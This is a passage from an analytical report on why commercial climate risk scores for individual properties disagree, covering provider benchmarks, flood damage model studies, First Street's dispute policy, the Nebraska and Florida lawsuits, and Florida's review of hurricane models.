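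That is hardly better than chance, although it is much higher than 12%. If the companies had chosen their 30% and 33% of addresses at random, they would both have expected a rise at about 10% of all the addresses and given the same answer at 57%.

Some of the mismatch comes from the scales. Jupiter's has five levels and XDI's has three. Many of Jupiter's addresses were already at the top level, so their scores couldn't rise even if the danger grew. XDI also bases its scores on the share of an asset's value at risk, while Jupiter uses the hazard itself, such as the annual chance of wildfire. Karl Mallon, XDI's co-founder, told Insurance Journal that very big differences usually mean the companies "are doing different things", such as including or leaving out grass fires.

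The companies agreed more about coastal flooding in New York City. Jupiter expected the risk to rise by 2100 at 53% of 90 addresses, XDI at 23%, and both at 21%, so Jupiter expected a rise at nearly every address where XDI did. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.55, mainly because both companies gave higher scores to buildings near the water. In the rest of New York State, the companies put too few addresses above their lowest category for the rankings to be very informative.

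Two providers and 342 addresses are a small sample, and providers confident enough to share their data may not be typical. Carrier Management reported that a British industry group has since compared 13 providers and also found that ratings varied widely. Chegwidden and colleagues warn that a company can pick whichever of several assessments suits it. An insurer might use a high estimate to justify raising rates, and a business might show investors a low one.

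### Why the percentages can't be compared

News reports often put 24%, 21% and 12% side by side, as if they were marks in the same exam. The invented providers from earlier in this section, which rated 50 of 1,000 houses as dangerous and had 25 in common, show how much depends on the measure:

| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Houses given the same rating by both providers | 95% |
| One provider's dangerous houses that the other also rates as dangerous | 50% |
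| Correlation between the two sets of estimates | 0.47 |
| Houses both rate as dangerous, as a share of those rated dangerous by either | 33% |
| Houses both rate as dangerous, as a share of all houses | 2.5% |

Schubert and colleagues' 24% corresponds to the 33% in this table, although they measured land instead of houses. CarbonPlan's 12% corresponds to the 2.5%.

Converting CarbonPlan's result to the Los Angeles measure gives 12 ÷ (30 + 33 − 12), which is also 24%. But the flood models agree far more than chance would explain, while the wildfire scores agree only slightly more. Each wildfire company expected the risk to rise at nearly a third of the California post offices, so choosing post offices at random would have produced about 19% on this measure. First Street and PRIMo each put roughly 5% of Los Angeles residents at risk, and two flood maps that each covered a random 5% of the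 city would overlap by less than 3%.

New York City's 21% was close to the highest figure possible, because XDI expected a rise at only 23% of the addresses. It is unrelated to Bloomberg's 21% for Los Angeles.

*Problems with binary pattern measures for flood model evaluation* shows that, on the same measure, an identical error in water height gives a model a worse score for a small flood than for a large one. The drop in agreement in Los Angeles, from 24% for the 100-year flood to 16% for the 20-year flood, may therefore overstate how much more the models differ on frequent floods.

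## Why do providers given the same property reach different answers?

Two providers' figures for a house can differ because the providers measure different things or because they believe different things about the house and its surroundings. Comparing finished scores doesn't separate these causes. Two benchmarks come closer to doing so because each sent several providers the same list of properties and asked about their methods.

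GARP ran the larger benchmark in 2025 for the Climate Financial Risk Forum, an industry group that British financial regulators convene. Thirteen providers assessed 100 homes and commercial buildings in Britain, mainland Europe, the United States and Asia under one high-emissions scenario. The main comparisons were for a 1-in-200-year event in 2030. Some providers rated a building as highly exposed to flooding when others found no exposure.

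*Why Vendors Disagree* (Steinberg, 2026) reports a smaller benchmark for the Investor Leadership Network, a group of 13 large institutional investors. Seven providers assessed an invented portfolio and answered 24 questions about their methods. Six of them had also taken part in GARP's study, so the two studies cover mostly the same companies.

GARP relied on a one-off questionnaire and calls its results indicative. A bank buying the data would have talked to the provider and cleared up misunderstandings, so the study may overstate the disagreement a careful customer would see. Both benchmarks also kept the results anonymous, so a buyer can't find out which providers gave the strangest answers. Some providers may have taken part only because they would be anonymous. First Street, Climate X and Riskthinking.AI all joined GARP's study, although Chegwidden and colleagues had failed to get data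 from any of them for a comparison that named the companies.

### Finding the building

GARP separately tested how providers locate properties, using 20 properties whose addresses ranged from complete to vague. Ten providers returned coordinates. One placed a well-known Boston store on a similarly named road in Atlanta, 1,507 kilometres from the median of the providers' locations. The providers' coordinates were generally closer together when the address was fuller, but still differed noticeably when it was complete.

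A customer would probably notice if a provider placed a Boston store in Atlanta. Smaller location errors are harder to spot and can matter just as much for flood estimates. On a map with 30-metre squares, a house misplaced by 40 metres gets the flood depth of a different square, though the same error would hardly change its heat estimate.

GARP also accidentally tested how providers handle wrong coordinates when it left the minus sign off one longitude, which placed a Scottish property in the North Sea. Some providers asked what to do, some returned no result, some used the street address instead, and others reported hazards for the location in the North Sea.

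### Assumed warming

All 13 providers were meant to use the same emissions scenario, but the warming they assumed by 2100 ranged from 3.2°C to 5.7°C. Part of this gap comes from different baselines. Most providers measured warming from 1850–1900, but some initially used a later, warmer period such as 1986–2005, which gives a lower figure for the same future. One provider didn't offer the scenario and substituted a high-end figure from a different scenario, which ended in 2080.

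GARP found no sign that differences in assumed warming explained which providers forecast deeper floods. The results for wind were similar. The differences in assumed warming are large, but they seem to explain little of the providers' disagreement about individual buildings.

The choice of climate model may matter more for some providers. For each hazard, one of Steinberg's seven providers picks the single climate model with the greatest relative increase. It uses the driest model for drought and the wettest for flood. Its figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to a best estimate, and they will differ from another company's average even if both companies understand the climate equally well.

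### Different measures of the same hazard

GARP asked providers how many days a year would be hotter than 35°C. For one property in Hong Kong, the answers ranged from 0 to 192. The provider that answered 0 had classed the property as not exposed to heat, which didn't mean it expected no such days.

Wind speeds were also hard to compare because providers measured them over different periods. A storm's strongest three-second gust is faster than its ten-minute average, so two providers could agree about a cyclone and still report different speeds. For wildfire, the providers supplied fire-weather indices, probabilities and flame lengths, and GARP gave up comparing them. Flood depth in metres was the most consistent measure, but some providers modelled river and rainfall flooding together, some reported the worse of the two, and some included flooding from the sea.

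Steinberg asked providers which hazards most threatened each of three buildings, taking vulnerability and likely losses into account. No two providers agreed on the top two hazards. Most of them agreed on the main hazard for only one building, a warehouse in Singapore, where six of the seven chose extreme heat.

This is a demanding test if providers must match on both hazards for all three buildings. Two providers that agreed on each of the six choices 60% of the time would match on all six less than 5% of the time. To rank heat against flood, a provider must also put both on a common scale, and each provider has its own. But one provider seems to have made a plain mistake when it listed wildfire as a key hazard for the Singapore warehouse, which stands in an industrial area with almost nothing to burn. Steinberg suspects that the provider's model is based only on weather, not vegetation.

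### Defences and water depth

A model that leaves out a sea wall will show deeper water behind the wall than a model that includes it. GARP therefore asked providers for flood depths both with and without defences. The depths varied between providers by a similar amount in both cases, which suggests that defences weren't the main cause of disagreement. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of answers came from different groups of providers.

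The providers' estimates of flood depth differed more in metres for rarer floods, but less relative to the average depth. The measure also changes which region looks most uncertain, because Britain had the smallest spread in metres but generally the largest relative to the average depth.

Steinberg gave six providers the exact coordinates of 11 points on a toll road beside the Seine and the Marne near Paris, and asked about a 100-year flood in mid-century. All six expected flooding at one point, close to where the rivers meet. Across the 11 points, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.008. A kappa of 1 means the providers always agree, and 0 means they agree as often as they would if they marked the same overall share of points at random.

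The result is less alarming than it sounds because any depth above zero counted as a flood, so a provider that predicted a millimetre of water disagreed with one that predicted none. All the points were also along a riverside road, where small differences in elevation determine whether a model predicts flooding. The same models would have agreed more often if the sample had included some hilltops.

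Elevation is a likely source of real error, though. Steinberg notes that even some leading elevation maps can be wrong by up to a metre. For the house by the creek in the first section, raising the floor by three feet, or about a metre, cut the average annual loss (AAL) from $650 to $100. Two providers with different elevation maps could therefore produce AAL estimates that differ by a factor of more than six, even if they agreed on everything else.

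### The same water, different damage

GARP compared eight providers' estimates of the share of each building's value that a 1-in-200-year flood would destroy. The correlation between pairs of providers ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. A provider may predict less damage because it predicts shallower water, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of the damage functions.

Molinari, Scorzini and colleagues (2020), in *Are flood damage models converging to “reality”?*, removed that difficulty by giving nine damage models the same water depths for a 2002 flood in Lodi, northern Italy. The teams running the models received data on 877 buildings in the flooded area but didn't see the owners' damage claims until they had submitted their estimates.

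The totals ranged from €12 million to €155 million. For individual buildings, the highest estimate was on average 28 times the lowest. Part of the gap arose because some models apply the damage percentage to the value of the flooded floors and others to the value of the whole building. But three of the models used the same total building value, €889 million, and still estimated damage of €29 million, €102 million and €155 million. Because the flooding was also the same, this fivefold difference came from the damage functions alone.

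Some of these models were applied far from where they were developed. The one that gave €102 million was designed for Alpine floods full of sediment, and the one that gave €155 million used Japanese surveys going back to 1954. Commercial providers can have the same problem because, according to Steinberg, they commonly use damage data from the United States or western Europe for buildings elsewhere. Several use FEMA's Hazus software, although the agency advises against applying its loss estimates to individual buildings. This limitation affects estimates for American homes too.

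### Scoring the methods

Steinberg also graded each provider's methods from 0 to 2 for rigour, completeness and transparency in eight areas, including climate models and advice on reducing risk. All seven got a 1 for how rigorously they test climate models. Four run the tests themselves and three rely on tests by the suppliers of public climate data. None measures how closely its climate models agree with one another. On transparency, five providers fully documented the sources of their vulnerability estimates, and four fully documented how they turn physical damage into financial loss.

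The grades are useful for deciding what to ask a provider, but they don't measure accuracy. Steinberg worked from the providers' own descriptions, which included no validation results, and acknowledges that the grading was partly subjective. A provider with a good model and poor documentation would get low marks. Scores can also be tested against insurance claims, which Steinberg overlooks in arguing that only the methods can be evaluated today. The study is more convincing when it advises that most of the methods are good enough for screening a portfolio, but not for deciding whether to spend money at a particular site.

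### Differences of definition and differences of fact

Every cause described so far can produce either kind of disagreement:

| Cause | Difference of definition | Difference of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The centre of the plot or its lowest corner | Boston or Atlanta |
| Warming | Measured from 1850–1900 or from 1986–2005 | How strongly the climate responds to emissions |
| Hazard | Peak gust or ten-minute average | How strong a 1-in-200-year storm is |
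| Defences | Included or left out | Whether the levee would hold |
| Damage | A share of the flooded floors' value or of the whole building's | What a metre of water ruins |

A customer can resolve a difference of definition by asking the provider, for example, whether a flood score accounts for floor height. Differences of fact are harder to resolve. Checking an address takes minutes and measuring floor height takes a visit, but finding out how deep a 200-year flood would be may take decades of records. GARP couldn't say how much of the spread each cause explains. To find out, someone would have to hold one step constant at a time, as Molinari and colleagues did with water depth.

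Chegwidden and colleagues compared rankings, which avoids differences over where each company draws the line between "low" and "high" risk. They treat a difference in ranking as more fundamental. But rankings can still differ because companies define risk differently. For example, a ranking by flood depth will place a raised house at higher risk than a ranking by expected damage will.

### What disagreement proves

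If two providers estimate the same quantity, such as the depth of a 200-year flood at a given point with the levees in place, and get different answers, at least one of them is wrong, and both may be. The same is true of average forecasts for a large group of houses but, as explained earlier, not of the chance given to a single house.

Comparing providers' answers doesn't show which provider is wrong, even when most of them agree. In Lodi, Molinari and colleagues could compare the estimates from nine models with claims for 345 of the buildings. The model with the lowest total, about a quarter of the average, came closest to the claims. Discarding the extreme estimates would therefore have removed the most accurate one. Its accuracy was partly luck, because the model assumed no damage in shallow water, including at some buildings whose owners reported significant losses.

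Agreement between models can also mislead. Molinari and colleagues found that the Lodi models' estimates for individual buildings correlated well with one another but hardly at all with the claims. That is a reason to give agreement little weight for individual buildings, although they advise that it can increase trust when there are no data to test the models, especially if the models come from similar places.

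Models that use the same data can agree because they share its errors. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compared property records from Cotality and another large data company, ATTOM, with official records of home sales in Cook County, Illinois. Each company had the price wrong by more than 5% in about 1.5% of the sales that the researchers could match. If the errors were independent, about 30 sales would have been wrong in both datasets. Instead, 1,512 were, and the two companies gave the same wrong price in 99.8% of them.

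The most likely explanation is a 2018 Federal Trade Commission order that required Cotality to share data with its competitor. A flood model doesn't need a sale price, but the companies also sometimes recorded a single-family house as a condominium, which could lead a modeller to choose the wrong damage function. Two providers that bought such records would then make the same mistake and seem to confirm each other. Climate risk providers also share other inputs. Steinberg found that most of the seven use public collections of climate models, often the same NASA dataset.

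### Would an average be better?

Figueiredo, Schröter and colleagues (2018) warn in *Multi-model ensembles for assessment of flood losses and associated uncertainty* that relying on any single flood loss model is likely to give inaccurate estimates, and they favour combining several. Steinberg proposes a voluntary comparison of climate risk providers' models, based on an international project in which climate scientists run their models under common rules. Chegwidden and colleagues want a similar comparison but doubt that companies will volunteer, so they think regulators should require it.

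Averaging works well against errors that differ from one provider to the next, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. It does nothing about an error that they all share. If the individual errors are independent and similar in size, the typical error of an average of *n* providers is:

**√(shared error² + individual error² ÷ *n*)**

Suppose a house's true average annual loss (AAL) is $1,000. Every provider uses a damage function that makes its estimate $300 too high, and each also makes its own errors, typically of about $400. One provider's estimate will typically be off by $500, an average of four by about $360, and an average of 16 by about $316. Adding more providers will bring the typical error closer to $300 but not below it, because the damage function adds the same $300 to every estimate.

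The shared error also cannot be detected from the spread of the estimates. With 16 providers, the average would be about $1,300, and the usual calculation would put the true figure between $1,100 and $1,500. That range excludes the right answer, and adding providers would narrow it further.

Something like this happened in Lodi, where all nine models overestimated the claims for the 345 buildings. The highest total was 14 times the claims. If the models' totals for Lodi were in the same proportions as their totals for the whole flooded area, their average was about 4.5 times the claims, and six of the nine models were closer than the average. The median, which extreme estimates affect less, would still have been about 2.6 times the claims.

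Part of that excess came from another difference of definition. The models mostly estimated the cost of full repair, but Molinari and colleagues think many owners claimed only what it cost to make the house usable again, partly because they expected little compensation. Of the 345 claims, 44 were for less than €1,500, including some for buildings that had stood in about a metre of water.

Averaging makes sense only after someone has dealt with such differences. The midpoint between 0 and 192 hot days in Hong Kong is 96, which no provider forecast, and an average of the flood risks of a Boston store and an Atlanta road describes neither. A simple average also gives extra weight to related models. First Street built its original flood model with Fathom, and both companies took part in GARP's study. If their current models still share some errors, an average of the 13 would count those errors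 twice.

Customers may get more from knowing where providers disagree than from an average. Roth and colleagues suggest that when two good models still differ about a few people, those cases should get expert attention, or the person should get the benefit of the doubt. For a house, this could mean sending someone to measure the floor height. The suggestion depends on such cases being rare, and the researchers make them rare by first correcting the models against outcomes. According to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), that method starts with two models trained on the same data, but competing providers don't normally have shared training data. Without that correction, there are far too many cases. Even the one house in 20 with the widest gaps in the Philadelphia Fed's comparison would come to about four million homes.

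## Can a homeowner see, challenge or correct a score?

An owner who measures the height of the floor, or discovers that a report describes the wrong building, might expect the provider to correct the score. First Street, whose scores buyers are most likely to see, has a policy of not changing them in response to individual complaints. Two states and a New York couple have sued the company, partly over scores they consider wrong. (The scores that insurers buy are a separate matter, with their own rules on appeals.)

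### What an owner can see

Anyone can type an address into First Street's website and see free scores for flood, fire, wind, air quality and heat. The reasons for a score are harder to get. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's complaint, a visitor who wants the home's flood history or damage forecast has to provide personal details, start a free trial or pay. Even then, First Street may withhold some of the underlying data as proprietary.

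A paying customer can also adjust the home's details to get what First Street calls "the most accurate estimate of risk". The adjustments affect only that customer's report and don't directly change the public scores. This is partly reasonable for flood, because a detail such as a raised floor wouldn't affect the score anyway. The owner can show the paid report to a buyer who asks, but most buyers will see only the public score.

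### Why Zillow took the scores down

Zillow added First Street's scores to its listings in September 2024, calling the information a "critical factor in home-buying decisions". By early December 2025, it had replaced the scores with a link to First Street's site. Garza reports that Zillow made the change after the California Regional Multiple Listing Service complained. Such services run the shared databases where agents advertise homes, and sites such as Zillow depend on their data.

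Art Carter, the service's chief executive, objected to the flood probabilities, saying that entire neighbourhoods showed a 50% chance of flooding that year and a 99% chance within five years, although they had not flooded for 40 to 50 years. Decades without a flood are strong evidence against a rating that high, unless floods went unrecorded or conditions have changed. But Carter didn't name the neighbourhoods or give the number of listings in his statement to Garza, so an outsider can't check his claim from it.

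Carter said the service was "fully supportive" of showing the 1-to-10 scores because they contain no specific probability. The service asked Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com to remove only the predicted percentages and the flood maps. But First Street calculates the scores from the same probabilities, so if the model is wrong about a neighbourhood, the scores there are wrong too. A mistaken 9 out of 10 can still put buyers off, and the error is harder to notice without the percentage.

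Zillow told Garza that it changed the display to meet the differing requirements of listing services and to show every customer the same thing. It didn't say the scores were inaccurate, and it called First Street "the standard for climate risk financial modeling". Nebraska presents the removal as a sign that the industry has noticed the scores' faults, but pressure from a supplier of listings would explain it equally well.

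According to the Nebraska Attorney General, First Street's chief executive, Matthew Eby, defended the models to CNN as "built on transparent, peer-reviewed science". The company has told owners who object that their homes have never flooded that heavier rain in a changing climate can give such a home a high score. That could explain a risk that grows over 30 years, but it is a poor explanation for a 50% chance of flooding this year in a place that has stayed dry for four decades.

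Other sites continued to show First Street's data:

| Site | What its listings showed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow | A link to First Street's site | Since late 2025 |
| Redfin | Flood score and 30-year chance of flooding | March 2026 |
| Realtor.com | Flood score | March 2026 |
| Homes.com | First Street risk data | December 2025 |

After Zillow removed the scores, Redfin publicly reaffirmed that it would keep them. The March 2026 entries come from Omaha listings that Nebraska cites in its complaint, so they don't show whether either site has removed the percentages from listings in California, where the objection came from.

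### First Street's policy on disputes

The Nebraska Attorney General quotes First Street's web page "Disputing Property Scores", which states that the company generally does "not update Factor scores based on individual requests or disputes" and that an owner "should not expect a personalized response". First Street says this is because the scores come from rigorous scientific analysis and should be objective. It advises owners to read the detailed information that accompanies the score, although some of that is behind the paywall.

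The policy has a better justification than the one First Street gives. Most complaints are about scores that are too high, so lowering the score for whoever asked would bias scores downwards, especially for the most persistent sellers, and give buyers less accurate information. Owners also tend to offer inconclusive evidence, such as a FEMA map that leaves out most rainfall flooding.

But this justifies demanding good evidence, not refusing every request. Someone at First Street could check a disputed address in minutes without revisiting the flood science. The company could also look for errors that make scores too low, so that corrections wouldn't all lower scores.

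Nebraska's complaint includes many owners' complaints from the website of the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that collects them from customers:

- One woman's 113-year-old home had never flooded, but First Street gave it an 89% chance of at least three feet of water within five years.
- Another owner's home scored 9 while adjacent homes on what the owner called identical ground scored 1.
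- A third owner's score had risen from 1 to 8 in about a year, although nothing nearby had changed.
- An economist who works on climate risk had a score of 9 for a house on a bluff. He thought the model had confused it with the low ground below.

Nobody appears to have verified these accounts, and people with believable scores have no reason to write to the Better Business Bureau. Some of the cases may also have ordinary explanations. A new version of the model could raise a score from 1 to 8 overnight, and a foot or two of ground level can determine whether a house floods. The first case is the hardest to explain. An 89% chance of flooding over five years is about 36% a year, and a house with that risk would almost certainly have flooded in the past century unless something had changed recently.

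First Street's replies often didn't address the point in dispute. It told one owner, whose home scored 9 while a neighbour's scored 1, that rain was likely to get heavier. Another owner who got a similar explanation pointed out that the house next door gets the same rain. Water can collect on one plot and run off the next, but First Street didn't identify any difference in the ground that would cause this. In another case, it replied that its data team had found the score accurate "based on our model and all available information". A check like that can catch clerical errors but not errors in the model.

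### When First Street has changed a score

The Haldane family was trying to sell the Asheville house that stayed dry through Hurricane Helene. Its flood score was 10, and their agent blamed the slow sale on buyers' fear of flooding. Some neighbouring homes on lower ground had lower scores. First Street wrote to the family that the house was in an "area of known limitation within our model". The company removed the rating after a local news outlet reported the case in July 2025.

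The Nebraska Attorney General calls the removal a clear admission that the rating was wrong, but it is closer to an admission that First Street didn't know the risk. Staying dry through Helene is still much better evidence against the rating than staying dry through an ordinary year, because a score of 10 should mean frequent, deep flooding, and a house that floods often would be expected to flood in a historic storm. The letter also suggests that First Street already knew its model was weak in that area, but buyers saw a 10 with no warning.

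The second correction involved John Simeone's house in New Hampshire, which was on the market with a flood score of 9. It stands 60 feet above the nearest river, and the rating on Zillow linked to a report for a different address. First Street fixed the address after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, and the score fell to 7. That took the house out of the "extreme" category. Billings and colleagues found that the "extreme" label alone lowers sale prices by 3.3%.

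A 7 is still a high score for a house so far above a river, but it could be right, because height above a river doesn't protect a house from rainwater running downhill. Another provider, HazardHub, rated the home's flood risk as extremely low. Correcting the address fixed a clear mistake, but an ordinary disagreement between providers remained.

In a third case, an owner complained to the Better Business Bureau that First Street's map showed a ditch running through the house. Roads and other ditches also appeared to run through homes nearby. First Street agreed to remove the property from its own site and from listing sites. If the whole map was misaligned, the neighbours' scores were probably unreliable too, and some may have been too low. Removing one property would not have corrected those scores for the neighbours or their buyers.

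All three owners got results only after press attention or a public complaint. Their objections also involved more than a long history without flooding: a wrong address, a misaligned map and an area where First Street had already identified a weakness. An owner with a surprising score should therefore first check that the report has the right address and that the map places the building correctly.

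### The lawsuits

A couple in Chappaqua, New York, sued Zillow for $500,000 over the sale of a home with a flood score of 9. The Nebraska Attorney General reports that they also sued First Street. According to Garza, the couple claim that the score stigmatised the house and made it unsellable at its real market value. They say First Street ignored a dammed stream and the town's stormwater controls, and that the house is outside FEMA's flood zone. The claim about what First Street ignored is more useful than the one about FEMA's zone, because an engineer could check whether the dam and the town's drains keep water away from the house.

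Nebraska sued First Street in a state court in Dakota County on 27 August 2026, alleging violations of two consumer protection laws in 26 counts. The state mainly accuses First Street of advertising its scores as accurate, transparent and peer-reviewed without telling buyers how uncertain the scores are. It says it isn't demanding perfect accuracy. It wants the court to stop these practices, impose civil penalties and make First Street return money it acquired through them.

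The refunds might not help the owners at the centre of the case, because an owner who lost a sale over a wrong score usually paid First Street nothing. An order to stop the practices listed by the state could help more, depending on its terms, because the list includes First Street's failure to correct known errors.

Some of Nebraska's evidence concerns careless web pages:

- First Street's page for South Sioux City listed coastal flooding as a danger, about 1,000 miles from the sea.
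- Its wildfire page for McCook, a town in the south-west of the state, said that "Seattle" was investing in wildfire control.
- The McCook page also reported that 34 of the town's 32 infrastructure facilities were at risk.

The first two look like text copied from a template, so they are weak evidence about the model. The third is more worrying because First Street later changed the figure to 18 of 32, which is too large a correction for a typing error.

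The state's argument about insurance is weaker. The state cites a near-doubling of Nebraska's home insurance premiums between 2007 and 2020, but First Street put its first flood scores online only in 2020, and ordinary home insurance doesn't cover flooding. First Street lists Allstate as a customer, but the Philadelphia Fed's economists found that premiums for wind and wildfire mostly didn't follow First Street's estimates.

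Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued First Street on 23 October 2026. The state alleges that the company's scores are misleading under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and that they make homes sell more slowly and for less (Johnson, 2026, *Florida AG sues climate analytics provider First Street over home risk scores*). The research on the "extreme" label supports the claim about sales, but it doesn't show that the scores are misleading, since an accurate warning would also lower prices.

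Florida goes further than Nebraska in attacking First Street's motives. It accuses the company of "climate chicanery" and of selling fear to promote climate activism, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Uthmeier, a Republican, was running for re-election at the time. Madison Condon, the Boston University law professor, told Bloomberg that she has concerns about First Street's marketing, but that suits like this could discourage companies from providing climate risk data. She added that "scientific models can disagree without being willfully deceptive".

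MSCI, which sells indexes and analytics to investors, completed its purchase of First Street on 3 August (MSCI, 2026), before the states sued. Nebraska's complaint, filed more than three weeks after the purchase, wrongly describes the sale as still pending. MSCI did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the Florida suit.

### Does a score of 6 mean a 99% chance of flooding?

Nebraska accuses First Street of contradicting itself about a house in west Omaha. Redfin showed the house with a flood score of 6 and a 74% chance of flooding over 30 years. The state's Attorney General quotes First Street's rule that homes with at least a 99% chance "will have a Flood Factor of 6 or higher", and concludes that a 6 implies a chance of at least 99%.

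Under First Street's published thresholds, every home with a 99% chance of flooding scores at least 6, but a home with a lower chance can also score 6 if the expected water is deep enough. A home with a 74% chance scores at least 4, and deeper expected water can raise its score to 6, so the 74% chance and the score of 6 on Redfin are consistent.

Nebraska has a reasonable complaint about the presentation. A buyer who sees "6" beside "74%" can't tell that depth raised the score, and the state's lawyers evidently didn't realize that it had.

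Their comparison with a second house is harder to judge. The second house is about three-quarters of a mile away at a similar elevation and scores 1, which means its chance of flooding is less than 0.2% in every year analysed. The first house's 74% chance over 30 years is about 4.4% a year if the chance stays constant, so First Street rates it as at least 20 times as likely to flood. The state found no river or drainage channel between the two houses on Google's terrain map, and FEMA's flood map puts both in its lowest-risk zone. But neither map would show a dip in the ground where rainwater collects. Someone would have to survey the site to find out whether First Street had a good reason for the difference.

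### What did the peer reviewers review?

First Street's property pages describe its information as "transparent, unbiased, and peer-reviewed". Independent scientists did not review the flood score for each home, but the Nebraska Attorney General argues that a buyer who reads this description beside a score will think they did. On its FAQ page, First Street makes the narrower claim that the methods in its flood and wildfire models are "founded upon" peer-reviewed research.

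Two peer-reviewed papers, one from 2020 on the original flood model and one from 2022 on the wildfire model, describe complete national models, so Nebraska overstates its case when it suggests that only the models' components have had independent review. However, the flood paper predates the company's current simulation.

The state has a stronger case about wind. In February 2023, First Street's engineering partner Arup announced a "peer-reviewed wind model", and Eby said at the launch, "Everything we do, we publish, we put through the peer review process." But the journal received the wind paper only on 14 August 2023 and accepted it on 29 October. If those dates are right, Arup called the model peer-reviewed about eight months before the journal accepted the paper. In the meantime, Ed Kearns, First Street's chief data officer, said that the technique came from research published in 2006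 and that getting the results reviewed was "on our list of things to do".

Nebraska also questions First Street's list of academic partners. The company's website once advertised 180 research partners, including Brett Sanders, who later helped compare First Street's flood map of Los Angeles with his own team's. Sanders told The American Prospect, a magazine, that he hadn't done any work for First Street and that the company had required him to appear on the site in exchange for data. His account doesn't bear on whether the scores are accurate, but it suggests that buyers should be wary of taking a list of partners as a sign of scientific approval.

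### Is a score a fact or an opinion?

In the New York couple's case, Zillow argued in a court filing that a risk score is "not a statement of verifiable fact" but a forecast. This is mostly right for a single home. If the court agrees, an owner may struggle to show that a score was false.

But a score also depends on facts that someone can verify today. The wrong address in the New Hampshire report is a factual error, even though the score is a forecast, and so is a map that wrongly shows a ditch running through a house. Modellers can reasonably expect some leeway in predicting how heavy rain will be in 2050, but they have much less excuse for getting a location wrong.

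First Street also advertises its scores as "accurate and reliable at the property level", according to the Nebraska Attorney General. This is a factual claim about the model's performance, and it could be tested against insurance claims and flood records for large groups of homes. The evidence published so far doesn't support it. A company that advertises its scores this way would also find it awkward to defend them in court as mere opinions, an argument that Zillow, not First Street, made in New York.

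The California listing service accepts the 1-to-10 score but objects to the percentage. Nebraska makes the opposite complaint, alleging that showing "concrete scores, rather than probabilistic scores" gives buyers a false sense of certainty. Nebraska is right that the percentage is more informative, but a precise percentage can also mislead if it is shown without a range.

### Does First Street profit from high scores?

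The Nebraska Attorney General argues that First Street has a reason to exaggerate, because people who fear floods and fires will buy more data about them. The former nonprofit now makes most of its money from sales. *Cooley's *First Street Acquired by MSCI* (2026)* gives the price as $120 million in cash, with further payments possible over the following two years if revenue reaches certain levels. (Cooley is the law firm that advised First Street on the sale.)

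A provider's motive to exaggerate risk isn't evidence that its scores are biased, and some of its customers have reasons to resist exaggeration. An insurer that based its prices on exaggerated losses would lose its safest customers to competitors, so it has good reason to drop a provider that exaggerates. Listing sites depend on sellers and agents, who want lower scores, and Zillow's decision shows how effective their pressure can be. Home buyers are a weaker check on exaggeration because they get the score free and can't tell whether it is too high.

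First Street's estimates look more like the product of ordinary modelling error than of a deliberate policy of frightening customers, though there could still be a bias in particular places. Deliberately inflated estimates should be high nearly everywhere, but Dusseau and colleagues, whose results are awaiting correction, found First Street's flood losses higher than other models' in only 17 of 48 states. In the Philadelphia Fed's data, First Street's combined average for flood, wind and wildfire was about 20% above CoreLogic's, but a company such as CoreLogic has much the same incentive to exaggerate.

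The company has a clearer incentive not to correct errors. Checking a homeowner's evidence takes staff time and brings in no revenue, and the homeowner isn't usually a customer. As long as extra payments to the company's former owners depend on revenue, they have even less reason to want money spent on free corrections.

### The buyer's information and the seller's rights

Removing scores from listings mainly changes who knows about a home's risk. The seller may remember past floods, and insurers and lenders can still buy private data. A buyer without a score may have only the FEMA map, which misses many of the homes that flood. Zillow still links to the scores, but only buyers who click the link see them.

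The seller's case is that the owner bears the loss when a score is wrong. An owner doesn't ask First Street for a score but may lose thousands of dollars because of one. Under the company's stated policy, the owner can't make it correct even a plain error. According to the Nebraska Attorney General, when First Street released its flood scores in 2020, the Association of State Floodplain Managers warned against using them as the only source for decisions about a single property. The association thought the scores could complement FEMA's maps but were unsuitable for regulatory decisions, which need flood data that has "gone through due process".

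The two sides' positions are compatible, because First Street could keep publishing scores while correcting wrong addresses and map errors and warning buyers about places where it has little confidence in its model. In a private letter, it had already described the Haldanes' neighbourhood as one of those places. If that warning had appeared beside the score of 10 on the listing, buyers would have known more about the house, and the Haldanes would have had a fairer chance of selling it.

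## What must insurers and lenders prove about the models they use?

In most American states, a regulator has to approve a home insurer's rates and can review the models that help to set them. How closely regulators examine a model depends on the state. Florida sends specialists to question the modellers for days at a time. Regulators elsewhere may ask insurers to disclose the models they use but, according to Heitfield, don't typically certify or audit them. Lenders have less to prove than insurers. A company that only supplies scores to a listing site has nothing to prove to an insurance regulator, because no insurer uses those scores to set prices.

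### How Florida reviews a model

Florida set up its review of hurricane models in 1995, after Hurricane Andrew and the failure of several insurers. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, an insurer that files hurricane rates must use methods or models that the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has found "accurate or reliable", and may not adjust those methods or models. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out the process. A modelling company submits written evidence on six groups of standards, including meteorology, building damage and software quality. A team of outside specialists then visits the company, and the commissioners vote in public.

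The company can show its trade secrets to the visiting team and, in a closed session, to the commissioners. The law requires a recording of that session but keeps the recording from the public. The commission publishes the final submission, including the model's expected losses by zip code, which let Heitfield compare rival companies' models.

Each submission must compare the model's estimated losses with insurers' actual losses in recent hurricanes, from Irma in 2017 to Milton in 2024. One public form requires four such comparisons for homes, broken down by county, construction type or a similar category. Another form uses claims from Citizens, the state-created insurer, and the modeller may keep it secret.

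These comparisons could show, for example, that a model underestimates damage to wooden houses, but not whether it ranks two neighbouring wooden houses correctly. The modeller may also have tuned the model's damage functions on some of the same storms.

Reviewers also want to know which assumptions drive a model's results. To test this, the commission supplies 100 variations of a hurricane at each of three strengths, changing features such as the central pressure and the storm's forward speed. All 300 storms follow the same track west across southern Florida, and the modeller calculates the damage each would do to 682 identical one-storey masonry houses along it. Because the houses and the track are fixed, a reviewer can see how much the losses change when, for example, only the storm's width changes. At present, only new modellers and those that have substantially changed their wind calculations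 must do this. The commission will require it of every hurricane modeller under its 2027 standards, and plans an equivalent for flood models in 2029.

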